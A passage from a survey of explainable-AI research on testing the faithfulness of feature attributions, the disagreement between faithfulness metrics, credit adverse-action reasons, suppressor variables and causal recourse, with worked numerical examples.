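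Finally, a method that works on triangles or 20 artificial features may fail on a model with billions of parameters. This is a worry with any laboratory test, but it is more serious here because the artificial cases are deliberately simple. Haufe and colleagues nevertheless want tests with planted answers to become a standard requirement, including planted answers about the data. Those would expose methods that credit features unrelated to the target.

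### Why human approval is not enough

Real images and texts have no planted answer, but researchers can compare an explanation with a human answer instead. In the "pointing game", which Petsiuk and colleagues use alongside their own tests, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the box a person has drawn around the object. They explain that a correct explanation can fail this test. If a network recognises a car by the road beneath it, a correct heatmap highlights the road and scores a miss.

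DeYoung and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it agrees with what people would have marked, and faithful if the model relied on the features it includes. They measured both for the same models. On movie reviews, attention weights matched the words people had marked better than LIME did (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect), but LIME's words had more effect on the output (a comprehensiveness of 0.19 against 0.13). Neither measure can therefore substitute for the other, although LIME scored higher on both in two of the seven datasets.

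People's approval of an explanation is especially misleading when the explanation matters most. If a bank's model relied on applicants' birthplace, a loan officer would find an explanation that listed income, savings and guarantor more sensible than the true one. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily accept a map from a network trained on random labels, because the digit is still visible in the map.

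People can help test an explanation if their answers are checked against the model's outputs. In the anchors study, for example, they had to predict the outputs for new inputs. A convincing but false explanation would do badly in such a test. The score also depends on the readers, so a poor one may only mean that a true explanation was hard to understand.

### How reliable are the tests?

Because so many of these tests are imperfect, researchers have begun to evaluate them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reviews this work. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed methods that psychologists use to check whether the items of a questionnaire measure the same trait, and found that the common metrics for heatmaps do not measure the same kind of fidelity. Chan and colleagues counted how often each metric gives a faithful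 explanation a better score than a random one. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but a metric could meet it easily and still be useless for choosing between two good methods, which is what people mostly want metrics for.

Some unreliability comes from technical details that have little to do with faithfulness. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines tests that weaken each word of a text according to its score instead of deleting it. A method that gives high scores to many words then keeps more of the text than a method that gives them to only a few, and the model's confidence may stay higher just because more text remains. The paper corrects for the amount of information that each attribution is expected to remove. This makes the comparison fairer and also shows whether a method finds a few words that are enough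 for the output or a broad set that the model needs.

The quality of an explanation also depends on the data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation to several kinds of model on 32 datasets. It used two measures of faithfulness, two of stability and one of complexity, and compared inputs that every model classified correctly with those that every model got wrong. Explanations were not reliably better for the correctly classified inputs. Their quality seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features. A method's faithfulness score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another, and a published average is not a good reason to trust an explanation of one's own model.

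Adding more metrics does not solve the problem either. Quantus, a widely used software library, offers over 30. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) cites doubts about faithfulness metrics and concludes that faithfulness should not be the only criterion. Stability and brevity are useful properties, but they cannot make up for a doubtful faithfulness score, because an explanation that always named the same single feature would be perfectly stable and very short even if the model ignored that feature.

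The tests can disagree even when every score is exact, because they measure different properties of an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues prove that for any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, there are cases in which the two tests rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

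## Why do tests of faithfulness disagree, and how can one be chosen?

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, they rank two explanations of the model's output in opposite orders of faithfulness. Two such tests may still agree most of the time. When they disagree, the choice of test partly determines which explanation is judged more faithful.

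Tests of faithfulness can disagree, as they did for the loan applicant. Her gradient scored better on infidelity than her Shapley values when the test removed one feature at a time, but worse when it removed one or two.

### A reversal with four features

The proof by Shanklin and colleagues uses a model with four yes-or-no features. The input being explained has all four and scores 20. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12, while removing feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Features 1 and 2 alone score 1, features 2 and 3 score 7, features 3 and 4 score 6, and features 1 and 4 score 5. Infidelity compares the attribution's numbers with the drops from the four single removals. The other two tests use only the two features with the highest attribution values.

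| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

Each attribution does better on one test. The one in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but the model scores very low when given only features 1 and 2. Adding feature 3 or 4 raises the score to at least 18. The tests disagree even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

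The same conflict can arise from a simple rule. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has either both an income and savings or both a guarantor and collateral, and an applicant has all four. Her income and savings are enough for approval, but removing them doesn't change the decision, because she still has the other pair. Her income and guarantor are not enough, but removing them breaks both pairs, so the bank refuses her. The explanation "income and savings" therefore scores higher on sufficiency, and "income and guarantor" scores higher on comprehensiveness.

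### The three parts of a test

To locate such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues write every test in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e; x, s) = A[ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here s is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs the test compares with x. The rule ℓ determines which responses count in the explanation's favour, and A combines the results into one number. For infidelity, ν draws random changes to the input, ℓ is minus the squared gap between the change in score predicted from the explanation and the actual change, and A is the mean.

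A test fits this form only if it evaluates the explanation by the model's scores at x and at the altered inputs. Remove-and-retrain tests don't fit, because they change the model. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing tests without changing how each ranks all explanations, and sort the tests by what they require.

| Demand | Test | Altered inputs | What counts in favour | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
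| Correspondence: the numbers should match or track changes in the score | Infidelity | Random changes to x | A small squared error in the predicted change | Mean |
| | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of n features replaced | Larger summed attributions going with larger falls | Correlation |
| Dependence: disturbing the named features should move the score | Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | A fall in the score | One comparison |
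| | Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Top-ranked features replaced, step by step | A fall in the score | Mean |
| | Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Noise added to top-ranked features | Any change in the score | Mean |
| Retained support or invariance: the named features should keep the score up, or changes to the others should leave it alone | Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | A high score | One comparison |
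| | Insertion | Top-ranked features restored, step by step | A high score | Mean |
| | Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | Noise added to the remaining features | Little change in the score | Mean |

Small differences in ℓ can matter even between tests in the same family. Suppose a bank's model approves someone despite a past bankruptcy, and an explanation names the bankruptcy as important. Removing the bankruptcy from the input raises the model's score. This counts against the explanation under comprehensiveness, which measures how far the score falls, but in its favour under a test such as PGI, which accepts a change in either direction.

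### Rival concepts, different specifications or measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement. First, people may hold rival concepts of faithfulness. For example, one person may require that the model's internal computation uses the named features, and another that removing them lowers the output. Second, people may share an incomplete concept and specify it differently for different uses. Third, they may agree on the exact quantity but make different errors in measuring it, for instance because they approximate the same distribution of altered inputs in different ways.

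They argue that these eight tests differ in specification, meaning the quantity each test defines. All eight share a standard of accuracy, because they judge an explanation by how the model's score responds to altered inputs. Measurement error can't explain the differences, because the rewritten tests reproduce the originals exactly and still define different quantities.

The argument against rival concepts is partly circular. The framework includes only tests that use the model's scores to judge explanations, so the table could never have included a test of internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to score-based tests.

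Their other argument is stronger. Accuracy requires a definite claim, and these explanations don't include one. "Income and savings" may mean that the approval depended on those features or that they were enough for it. A list of scores may be meant to predict the effects of changes, to rank the features or only to pick out the top few. Requiring accuracy doesn't settle which meaning is intended, so somebody has to decide that from the explanation's purpose.

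### Are some tests simply unreliable?

Others blame the tests themselves. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained decision trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. They explained each output by the pixels that the tree checked to reach it, weighted by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels were at each step. Because a tree is transparent, they considered these explanations perfect and expected the tests to give them perfect scores.

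On images with black backgrounds, two correlation tests averaged 0.79 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect, and a test similar to AOPC averaged 0.22. Infidelity, where 0 is perfect, ranged from 0 to 481. With textured backgrounds, the two correlation averages fell to 0.30 and 0.49. The study concluded that current metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

The loan model shows why that conclusion is too strong. Suppose a tree checks income first, then savings, and checks for a guarantor only if there are no savings. For the applicant who has all three, it checks only income and savings, so the "perfect" explanation gives credit to savings but not to the guarantor. A tree that checks for the guarantor before savings computes the same function, but its explanation gives credit to the guarantor and not to savings. Removing her savings alone changes neither tree's output, so infidelity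 correctly penalises a positive score for savings if it tests single removals.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' standard describes the route the computation took, so it is a rival concept of the kind the framework excludes. A perfect ranking also doesn't guarantee an AOPC of 1. The best ranking for the loan applicant produces falls of 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 3/4. The poor results on textured backgrounds are harder to dismiss, though the trees were different there too.

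Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, deliberately made explanations worse to see whether the tests' scores would fall. For a logistic regression, they scored each feature by its value times its coefficient, then swapped a growing share of the explanations between data points. A good test's scores should fall steadily as that share grows. This happened with a test that perturbs features in order of rank and measures the model's loss of performance, but not with prediction gap on important features (PGI).

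A difference in specification could also explain this result. In a logistic regression, adding noise to a feature changes the log odds by an amount that depends on the feature's coefficient, not its value. PGI therefore measures response, whereas the planted scores measure contribution. An explanation taken from another data point may describe response about as well as the point's own explanation.

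The same mismatch may explain why, on spam data, PGI with Gaussian noise ranked random scores above Integrated Gradients with the median email as its baseline. If neither an email nor the median email contains an informative word, Integrated Gradients gives that word zero attribution, but adding noise to that feature can still change the output.

PGI's ranking of the baselines also depended on how many top features it disturbed. With up to 11 features, the best baseline was a set of emails from the opposite class. With 12 to 41 it was a sample of the training data, and with more than 41 it was the median. Barr and colleagues suggest that the right test may depend on context, but there is no obvious reason why a spam filter should be tested with 11 features rather than 12.

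Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that test results similarly depend on details that researchers often leave unjustified, such as whether a removed pixel is replaced with the average colour or a random one. They also found that a test's ranking of heatmap methods can be inconsistent from one image to the next, so a method's good average score is weak evidence that any particular heatmap is faithful.

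Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, identify a more systematic flaw in several popular tests, which can give a perfect explanation the same score as one that adds irrelevant parts of the input. They study graph neural networks (GNNs), whose inputs are points joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. In a network with one layer, information reaches a point only from its direct neighbours, so a perfect explanation for the first point in a long chain names only its link to the second. Deleting that link cuts off the first point, and deleting every link in the chain has the same effect, so the tests give the same score to an explanation that names the whole chain.

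Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of the links an explanation names, chosen at random, so that padding the explanation with unimportant links makes the test less likely to delete an important one. When they enlarged some explanations from the top 30% of links to the top 90%, the score on their test fell from 54 to 34, while the score on an older test rose slightly, from 18 to 21. The older tests are defective if an explanation claims that everything in the set matters, because padding makes that claim false, but not if it claims only that the output depends on something in the set.

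Azzolin and colleagues also doubt that faithfulness is always a sensible design goal. An explanation is strictly faithful if no change outside it can affect the output at all. They prove that, for GNNs that represent all different inputs differently, a strictly faithful explanation of a whole graph's label must include the entire graph, and so is the same whatever the network has learned. They acknowledge that a looser requirement allows shorter and more informative explanations, so the result is an objection only to strict faithfulness.

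The best evidence that some tests fail comes from *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026). Some GNNs produce explanations along with their predictions. These explanations can be entirely unrelated to how the network infers its labels, either by accident or because an attacker wants to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. Most faithfulness tests can pass such an explanation, which is an error whatever specification is chosen. The paper's new test does detect these explanations.

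### Choosing a test by the claim

Sarpong and Commey advise using several different tests and reporting where they disagree. This guards against choosing whichever test makes an explanation look best, but someone still has to interpret any disagreement. If two tests are meant to check the same claim on the same kind of altered inputs, a disagreement suggests that at least one checks it badly. If one test measures dependence and the other sufficiency, both may be right, and the choice between them should depend on what readers will take the explanation to mean.

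Tests that work in similar ways also tend to rank explanation methods similarly, as *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found for heatmaps. Five favourable results from similar tests may therefore add little to a single result. The rankings diverged most when a test worked much like one of the explanation methods, so a method's success on a test that resembles it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

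*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan et al., 2022) judges tests by how often they rate a faithful explanation above a random one. This can't settle which test to choose. Judging tests by how they rank two serious explanations requires already knowing which explanation is more faithful, and that depends on the specification.

Azzolin and colleagues (2025) conclude that banks and other companies that certify their own explanations should disclose the test's settings, because a score means little without them. Shanklin and colleagues would also require reasons for those settings. These reasons can come from the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

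### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

Shanklin and colleagues try this out on adverse action notices. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act introduced this duty, and Regulation B implements it. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, a notice gives at most four specific reasons, such as "length of employment" or "bankruptcy".

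The official interpretation of Regulation B says that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may choose its own method of selecting reasons, and the interpretation gives two examples: naming the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants.

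The notices have two main purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons, which works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. The notices are also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and in 2026 it removed from Regulation B the "effects test", which concerned practices with discriminatory effects, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

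### The Wells Fargo procedure

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons, for which the bank later filed a patent application. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start with a model that predicts the probability of default and refuses anyone above a threshold. The procedure has four steps:

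1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Combine strongly correlated features, such as several measures of late payment, into one factor.
3. Divide the difference in log odds between the refused applicant and the reference among the factors, using Shapley values with the reference as the baseline.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

They illustrate it with simulated data on 50,000 customers and a threshold of 25%. The reference has the 75th-percentile value of every feature and a default probability of 1.6%. One refused applicant has a probability of 29.4%. Credit age, the time since someone's first credit product, accounts for 59% of the difference from the reference, and recent credit inquiries account for 36%. Another applicant has a probability of 85.8%. Late payments account for 76% of that difference and credit age for 30%, while balances have a small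 negative share that brings the total to 100%. Without grouping, this applicant's two largest shares would both have come from measures of late payment.

Shanklin and colleagues show that selecting the largest shares is the same as maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. This test replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, using the weights from Shapley's theory. A notice scores well if replacing more of the factors it names tends to lower the predicted risk further.

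### Which choices the legal setting supports

A reference close to the approval threshold suits this setting. A notice should explain why the lender refused an application rather than approving it, and a comparison with someone who barely passed shows the applicant what was missing. One of the official examples uses that comparison.

In the figures from Nair and colleagues, the applicant has a default probability of 29.4%, or −0.88 in log odds. The threshold is −1.10 and the reference is −4.12. The explanation therefore divides the gap of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference, although a fall of 0.22 would have been enough for approval. Fewer inquiries alone would probably have been enough, since their share was 1.17, but credit age comes first on the list.

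The procedure permits a closer reference, such as the nearest point on the boundary, which Nair and colleagues discuss. They worry that the boundary is an estimate and that a different reference for each applicant is hard to explain to customers. The law doesn't require the choice either, because the other official example compares the applicant with all applicants, including those the lender refused.

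How to treat joint effects remains an open question. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) add 4 to the log odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule assigns 2 each to the history and the utilisation, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the utilisation would remove the full 4. If the utilisation figure was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

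Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. Suppose a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would give neither factor any weight. The law requires the lender to give the principal reasons but does not specify how to rank factors that work together. It allows four reasons, so the lender in this example could name all four factors, but with more factors it would have to choose.

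The grouping of features can also decide the outcome. If the bank treated credit history and utilisation as one factor, it would head the list with a share of 4, but the applicant wouldn't know which entry to check. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) raises this problem for revolving credit, such as credit cards, where a large group share doesn't show whether the cause was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. Even if the shares add up exactly to the difference in scores, the bank can't tell from that which of these to name in the notice.

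## Does a correct explanation of the model say anything about the world?

A lender can truthfully tell an applicant which factors its model counted against her without telling her what makes people repay loans. She will probably read the explanation as a statement about borrowers, although it only describes the model. What is true of the model may not be true of borrowers, even when the model is as accurate as the data allow, because some features improve predictions without having any relation to the outcome.

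### Suppressor variables

Suppose repayment depends only on regular pay, and bonuses are pure luck. The bank records each applicant's total pay and bonus, but not the regular pay, so a good model subtracts the bonus from the total. The bonus then has as much weight as total pay, with a minus sign, although knowing only someone's bonus wouldn't help predict repayment. The bonus is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

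Haufe and colleagues discuss two mathematical examples. In the simpler one, X₂ is independent of the target Y, and the other feature is

X₁ = Y − X₂

The best linear model is f = X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly. Since the output equals Y, it is statistically independent of X₂, even though X₂ has the same weight as X₁. It is therefore unclear what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature.

In the other example, the features share only part of their noise. Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

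X₁ = Y + H₁

X₂ = H₂

where H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. X₂ contains no information about Y, but it helps to estimate the noise in X₁. The best estimate of H₁ from X₂ is c(s₁/s₂)X₂. The best classifier subtracts this from X₁ and predicts the sign of the result. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, they are:

w₁ = α and w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²)

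For s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor has slightly more weight than the only informative feature. With a larger s₁/s₂, its weight could be many times that of the informative feature. Adding the suppressor also raises accuracy to 97%, from 87% for the best classifier that uses only X₁.

According to Haufe and colleagues, suppressors are widespread in real data. For instance, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high.

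### The statistical association property

Many people take a high score to mean that a feature has something to do with the target. Haufe and colleagues turn this assumption into a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. A method has the property if a nonzero score always indicates an association:

e_j ≠ 0 ⇒ X_j and Y are statistically dependent

Here e_j is the score of feature j, and in practice "nonzero" means significantly different from zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that common methods give for the best classifier in the correlated-noise example. Any method with the property must give X₂ a score of zero.

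| Method | Result for the suppressor X₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient, and LIME up to a constant factor | w₂ |
| Partial dependence, and SHAP with marginal values | w₂x₂ |
| SHAP with conditional values | Generally not zero, and also depends on x₁ |
| Integrated Gradients | Not zero, unless x₂ equals its baseline |
| Nearest counterfactual | Changes X₂ as well as X₁ |
| Rise in squared error when X₂ gets zero weight | α²c²s₁² |
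| Rise in squared error when X₂ is shuffled (permutation importance) | 2α²c²s₁² |
| Average output among inputs with the same x₂ | 0 for every x₂ |
| FIRM, which measures how much that average varies | 0 |
| Pattern, the covariance between X₂ and the output | 0 |

The last three methods give zero because they measure how the output varies with X₂ in real data. The classifier removes the part of X₁ that X₂ could predict, so its output is independent of X₂. The other methods, except SHAP with conditional values, change X₂ separately from X₁, which breaks the correlation that made X₂ useful.

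Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested the same idea by simulation in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023). They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that separated the two classes was in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class was in the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. They trained linear classifiers on the images and measured how well each method's scores separated signal pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

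When the signal was strong, the classifiers were almost perfect, but LIME and permutation importance never scored far above 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, while Pattern and FIRM came close to 1. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contained only signal. But a low score doesn't mean a method was wrong about the classifier, because the standard came from the data and not from the classifier's weights.

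### Why removal tests and readable models don't help

A high score for X₂ would pass a faithfulness test that removes features. With the numbers used above, replacing X₂ with its average lowers the classifier's accuracy from 97% to 87%. Shuffling X₂ lowers it further, to 81%, because the classifier then subtracts noise that belongs to a different input. Training a new classifier without X₂ gives 87% again. All these tests correctly show that accuracy depends on X₂, but none shows whether X₂ carries information about the target or only helps the classifier remove noise from X₁.

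Readable models have the same problem. The formula f = X₁ + X₂ is fully visible, but what it implies about the world depends on where the features come from. Suppose X₁ is someone's wage, X₂ is their rental income, the two are independent, and Y is their sum. The best model is again X₁ + X₂, but X₂ is now a real part of the target. A method that uses only f gives the same explanation in both cases, so it can't be right about the world in both.

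Haufe and colleagues point out that readers can make the same mistake with additive models. They can also make it with sparse models, which use only a few features, because one of those features may be a suppressor. Following Rudin's advice to use readable models avoids the errors of an approximate explanation, but readers still need to know how the features are related to each other and to the target.

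### When an explanation should report a suppressor

Defenders of these methods can reply that an explanation of a model should report a suppressor, because the model depends on it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a noise probe in an unaffected region to clean up the signal. An engineer needs to know that the predictions will get worse if the probe fails, so a score of zero for the probe would be misleading. But a surgeon looking for the source of the seizures needs the probe to score zero, because its region is unaffected.

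The reply therefore works for questions about the function itself, such as which inputs a developer can drop or how a faulty entry would change the output. It also works for people who want to contest a decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a woman who is refused entry to an event because a model predicts a high risk of Covid, partly from her country of origin. She has grounds for a complaint if a different country of origin would have lowered the prediction, whatever the true relation between origin and infection.

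Checking a model for discrimination is harder. Suppose a hiring test understates women's ability by ten points and a model adds the ten points back. A correct explanation shows that the model depends on sex, but if a regulator made the company remove that input, the model would underrate women. Whether the law permits such a correction is a separate question, but nobody can consider it properly without knowing what role sex plays in the data.

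For other purposes the reply fails:

- **Discovery.** A biologist who follows up the features with the highest scores may spend years on one that has nothing to do with the disease.
- **Judging relevance.** Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that a doctor could decide whether to trust a flu diagnosis by looking at the symptoms that LIME highlights. If LIME highlights a suppressor, the doctor may reject a good model, or may come to believe that the suppressor is a sign of flu.
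- **Choosing interventions.** Changing a suppressor does nothing to the target.

### Pattern and its successors

Pattern, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, replaces the weights of a linear model with the covariance between each feature and the model's output:

a_j = Cov(X_j, f(X))

In the correlated-noise example, the covariance between X₂ and the model's output is α(cs₁s₂ − c(s₁/s₂)s₂²) = 0. Pattern uses the model's output instead of the true labels because covariance with the labels would describe only the task. If a badly trained model subtracted too much of X₂, its output would be correlated with X₂, and Pattern would show this.

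Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. They first fit a linear surrogate near the input, for example with LIME, and call its output ỹ. They then take real training data, give the points near the input more weight, and compute

a_j = Cov(X_j, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where λ keeps the result stable when there are few data points nearby. Their toy example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and independent noise d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best model is the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which cancels the noise.

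At an input with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 3, the gradient of that product is (3, 1, −2), so the suppressor x₃ seems more important than x₂. But the surrogate 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ equals 3s₁ + s₂, which doesn't depend on d. If s₁ and s₂ vary equally, the covariances of x₁, x₂ and x₃ with the surrogate are in the ratio 3 to 1 to 0, so x₃ is correctly assigned zero importance.

This calculation uses covariances from the whole population. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the data are spread about equally in every direction, so the correlations between features disappear and PatternLocal gives the same proportions as the gradient. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to include the correlation that makes x₃ a suppressor, but narrow enough for a linear surrogate to fit.

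XAI-TRIS is a benchmark of 40,000 artificial images per task, in which shapes made of four blocks determine the class. *EXACT* (2024) explains how suppressors arise in these images. Smoothing the noise makes background pixels correlate with pixels in the shape, so a network can use the background to remove noise from the shape. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on most of the nonlinear tasks. When the shapes could move and rotate against smoothed noise, however, simple edge detectors that ignore the model did as well or better.

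Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings on images with known answers, which users with real data don't have. PatternLocal needs training data near each input, and the data must be comparable across examples, like standardised medical scans rather than holiday photographs.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) identifies a deeper problem: considering features one at a time misses combinations. Suppose a disease affects people who have exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, so the statistical association property forbids a positive score for either, although together they determine who is ill. Researchers hope to discover such combinations with machine learning. PatternLocal's toy example has the same structure, because x₁ and x₂ are each independent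 of the label. PatternLocal is right to break the property by giving them credit, because the property is too strict as a general definition of relevance.

Martin and Haufe's own remedy relies on causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the blood glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise. A big breakfast can explain a high reading without diabetes. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are therefore less likely to have the disease, and ordinary Shapley values make carbohydrates seem to protect against it.

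Their version of Shapley values still considers features in combination, but treats the other features as set by an intervention instead of observed. If someone set the patient's glucose artificially, the reading would provide no information about diabetes, however large the breakfast was, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. Calculating this score requires knowing that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose and that neither affects the other.

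### Changing the output and changing the outcome

Causal knowledge matters even more when people want advice. Algorithmic recourse means giving someone actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision. A counterfactual can fail to provide such actions. In the bonus example, it could be that a refused applicant would have been accepted with the same total pay and a smaller bonus. But if she turned down her bonus, her total pay would fall by the same amount, and her score would not change.

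Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that people who act on a counterfactual can also end up changing more than they need to. In their example, a bank lends to people whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank reaches only $200,000. According to the counterfactuals, she needs to earn $25,000 more or save $5,000 more. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to her balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

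Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the features named in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if those features don't affect any others. Their alternative searches for the action that takes the least effort, and includes its effects on other features. For 50 refused applicants in a German credit dataset, actions based on counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the actions this method found when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on a simple causal model and on how the researchers measured effort.

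Even this causal version aims only at the model's output. In one example from König and colleagues (2022), a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops might get an infected visitor past the model, but they would not cure the infection. König and colleagues therefore look for the cheapest action a that makes the real outcome likely to be good:

P(Y = 1 after action a, given x) ≥ γ

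Here γ is the level of confidence the person wants. Someone who doesn't already meet this condition can meet it only by acting on causes of Y.

They compared the approaches in simulations where the true effects were known. In one, a model judged programmers partly by their activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Both counterfactuals and the method of Karimi and colleagues recommended only that rejected applicants improve their GitHub profiles, for instance by posting more changes, and hardly any became qualified. The new method recommended a degree or work experience, which took more effort but improved their skills. Other models trained on the same data also accepted these applicants about as often as the original did, but often rejected those who had only improved their profiles.

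Advice that changes only the output can also stop working if many people follow it and the developers then refit the model, as *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows. If rejected programmers start using tools that post changes automatically, GitHub activity stops indicating skill, and the refitted model stops relying on it. In a simulation based on college admissions data, refitting lowered the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual or ordinary causal advice by nearly 80%. The rate didn't change for those who had followed advice aimed at real improvement. The simulation made effects of the target easier to change than its causes, so the drop would be smaller where effects are hard to change without real improvement.

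The main obstacle is that people rarely have the causal knowledge this advice requires. Data on inputs and outcomes alone generally cannot supply it, because different causal structures can produce the same data. For example, if doctors give sicker patients just enough extra medicine to make up for their worse condition, the dose will be unrelated to recovery even though the medicine works. A weak association therefore doesn't prove that an intervention would fail. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) presents methods for finding recommendations that are likely to work when the exact causal model is unknown, but these methods still require some assumptions about which features affect which.

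### Starting from the question

Haufe and colleagues trace these failures to the order in which researchers work. They usually invent an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards, so nobody has stated what a correct result would be. They propose six steps instead:

1. Find out what information users and other affected people need.
2. Turn each need into a formal problem with stated requirements.
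3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data for which the correct answer is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

For a model that predicts a disease, a developer might want to know which inputs can be dropped, a physician which features are related to the disease, and a patient what to do about it. Stated formally, these are three different problems. The developer's answer depends on the model f and how accurate it has to be, the physician's requires data on the features and the disease, and the patient's requires causal knowledge, so a single list of scores cannot be correct for all three. Stating a problem formally can also show that there isn't enough information to solve it, as with recourse when nobody knows the causal structure.

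The second step is the most difficult, because nobody can prove that a formal definition captures what people wanted to know. The statistical association property, for example, was meant to help with scientific discovery but excludes genes that matter only in combination. A precise definition at least lets people see such a mistake. Haufe and colleagues recommend that people from different disciplines and professions agree on the definitions together.

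## What does one explanation reveal about the model's behaviour on other inputs?

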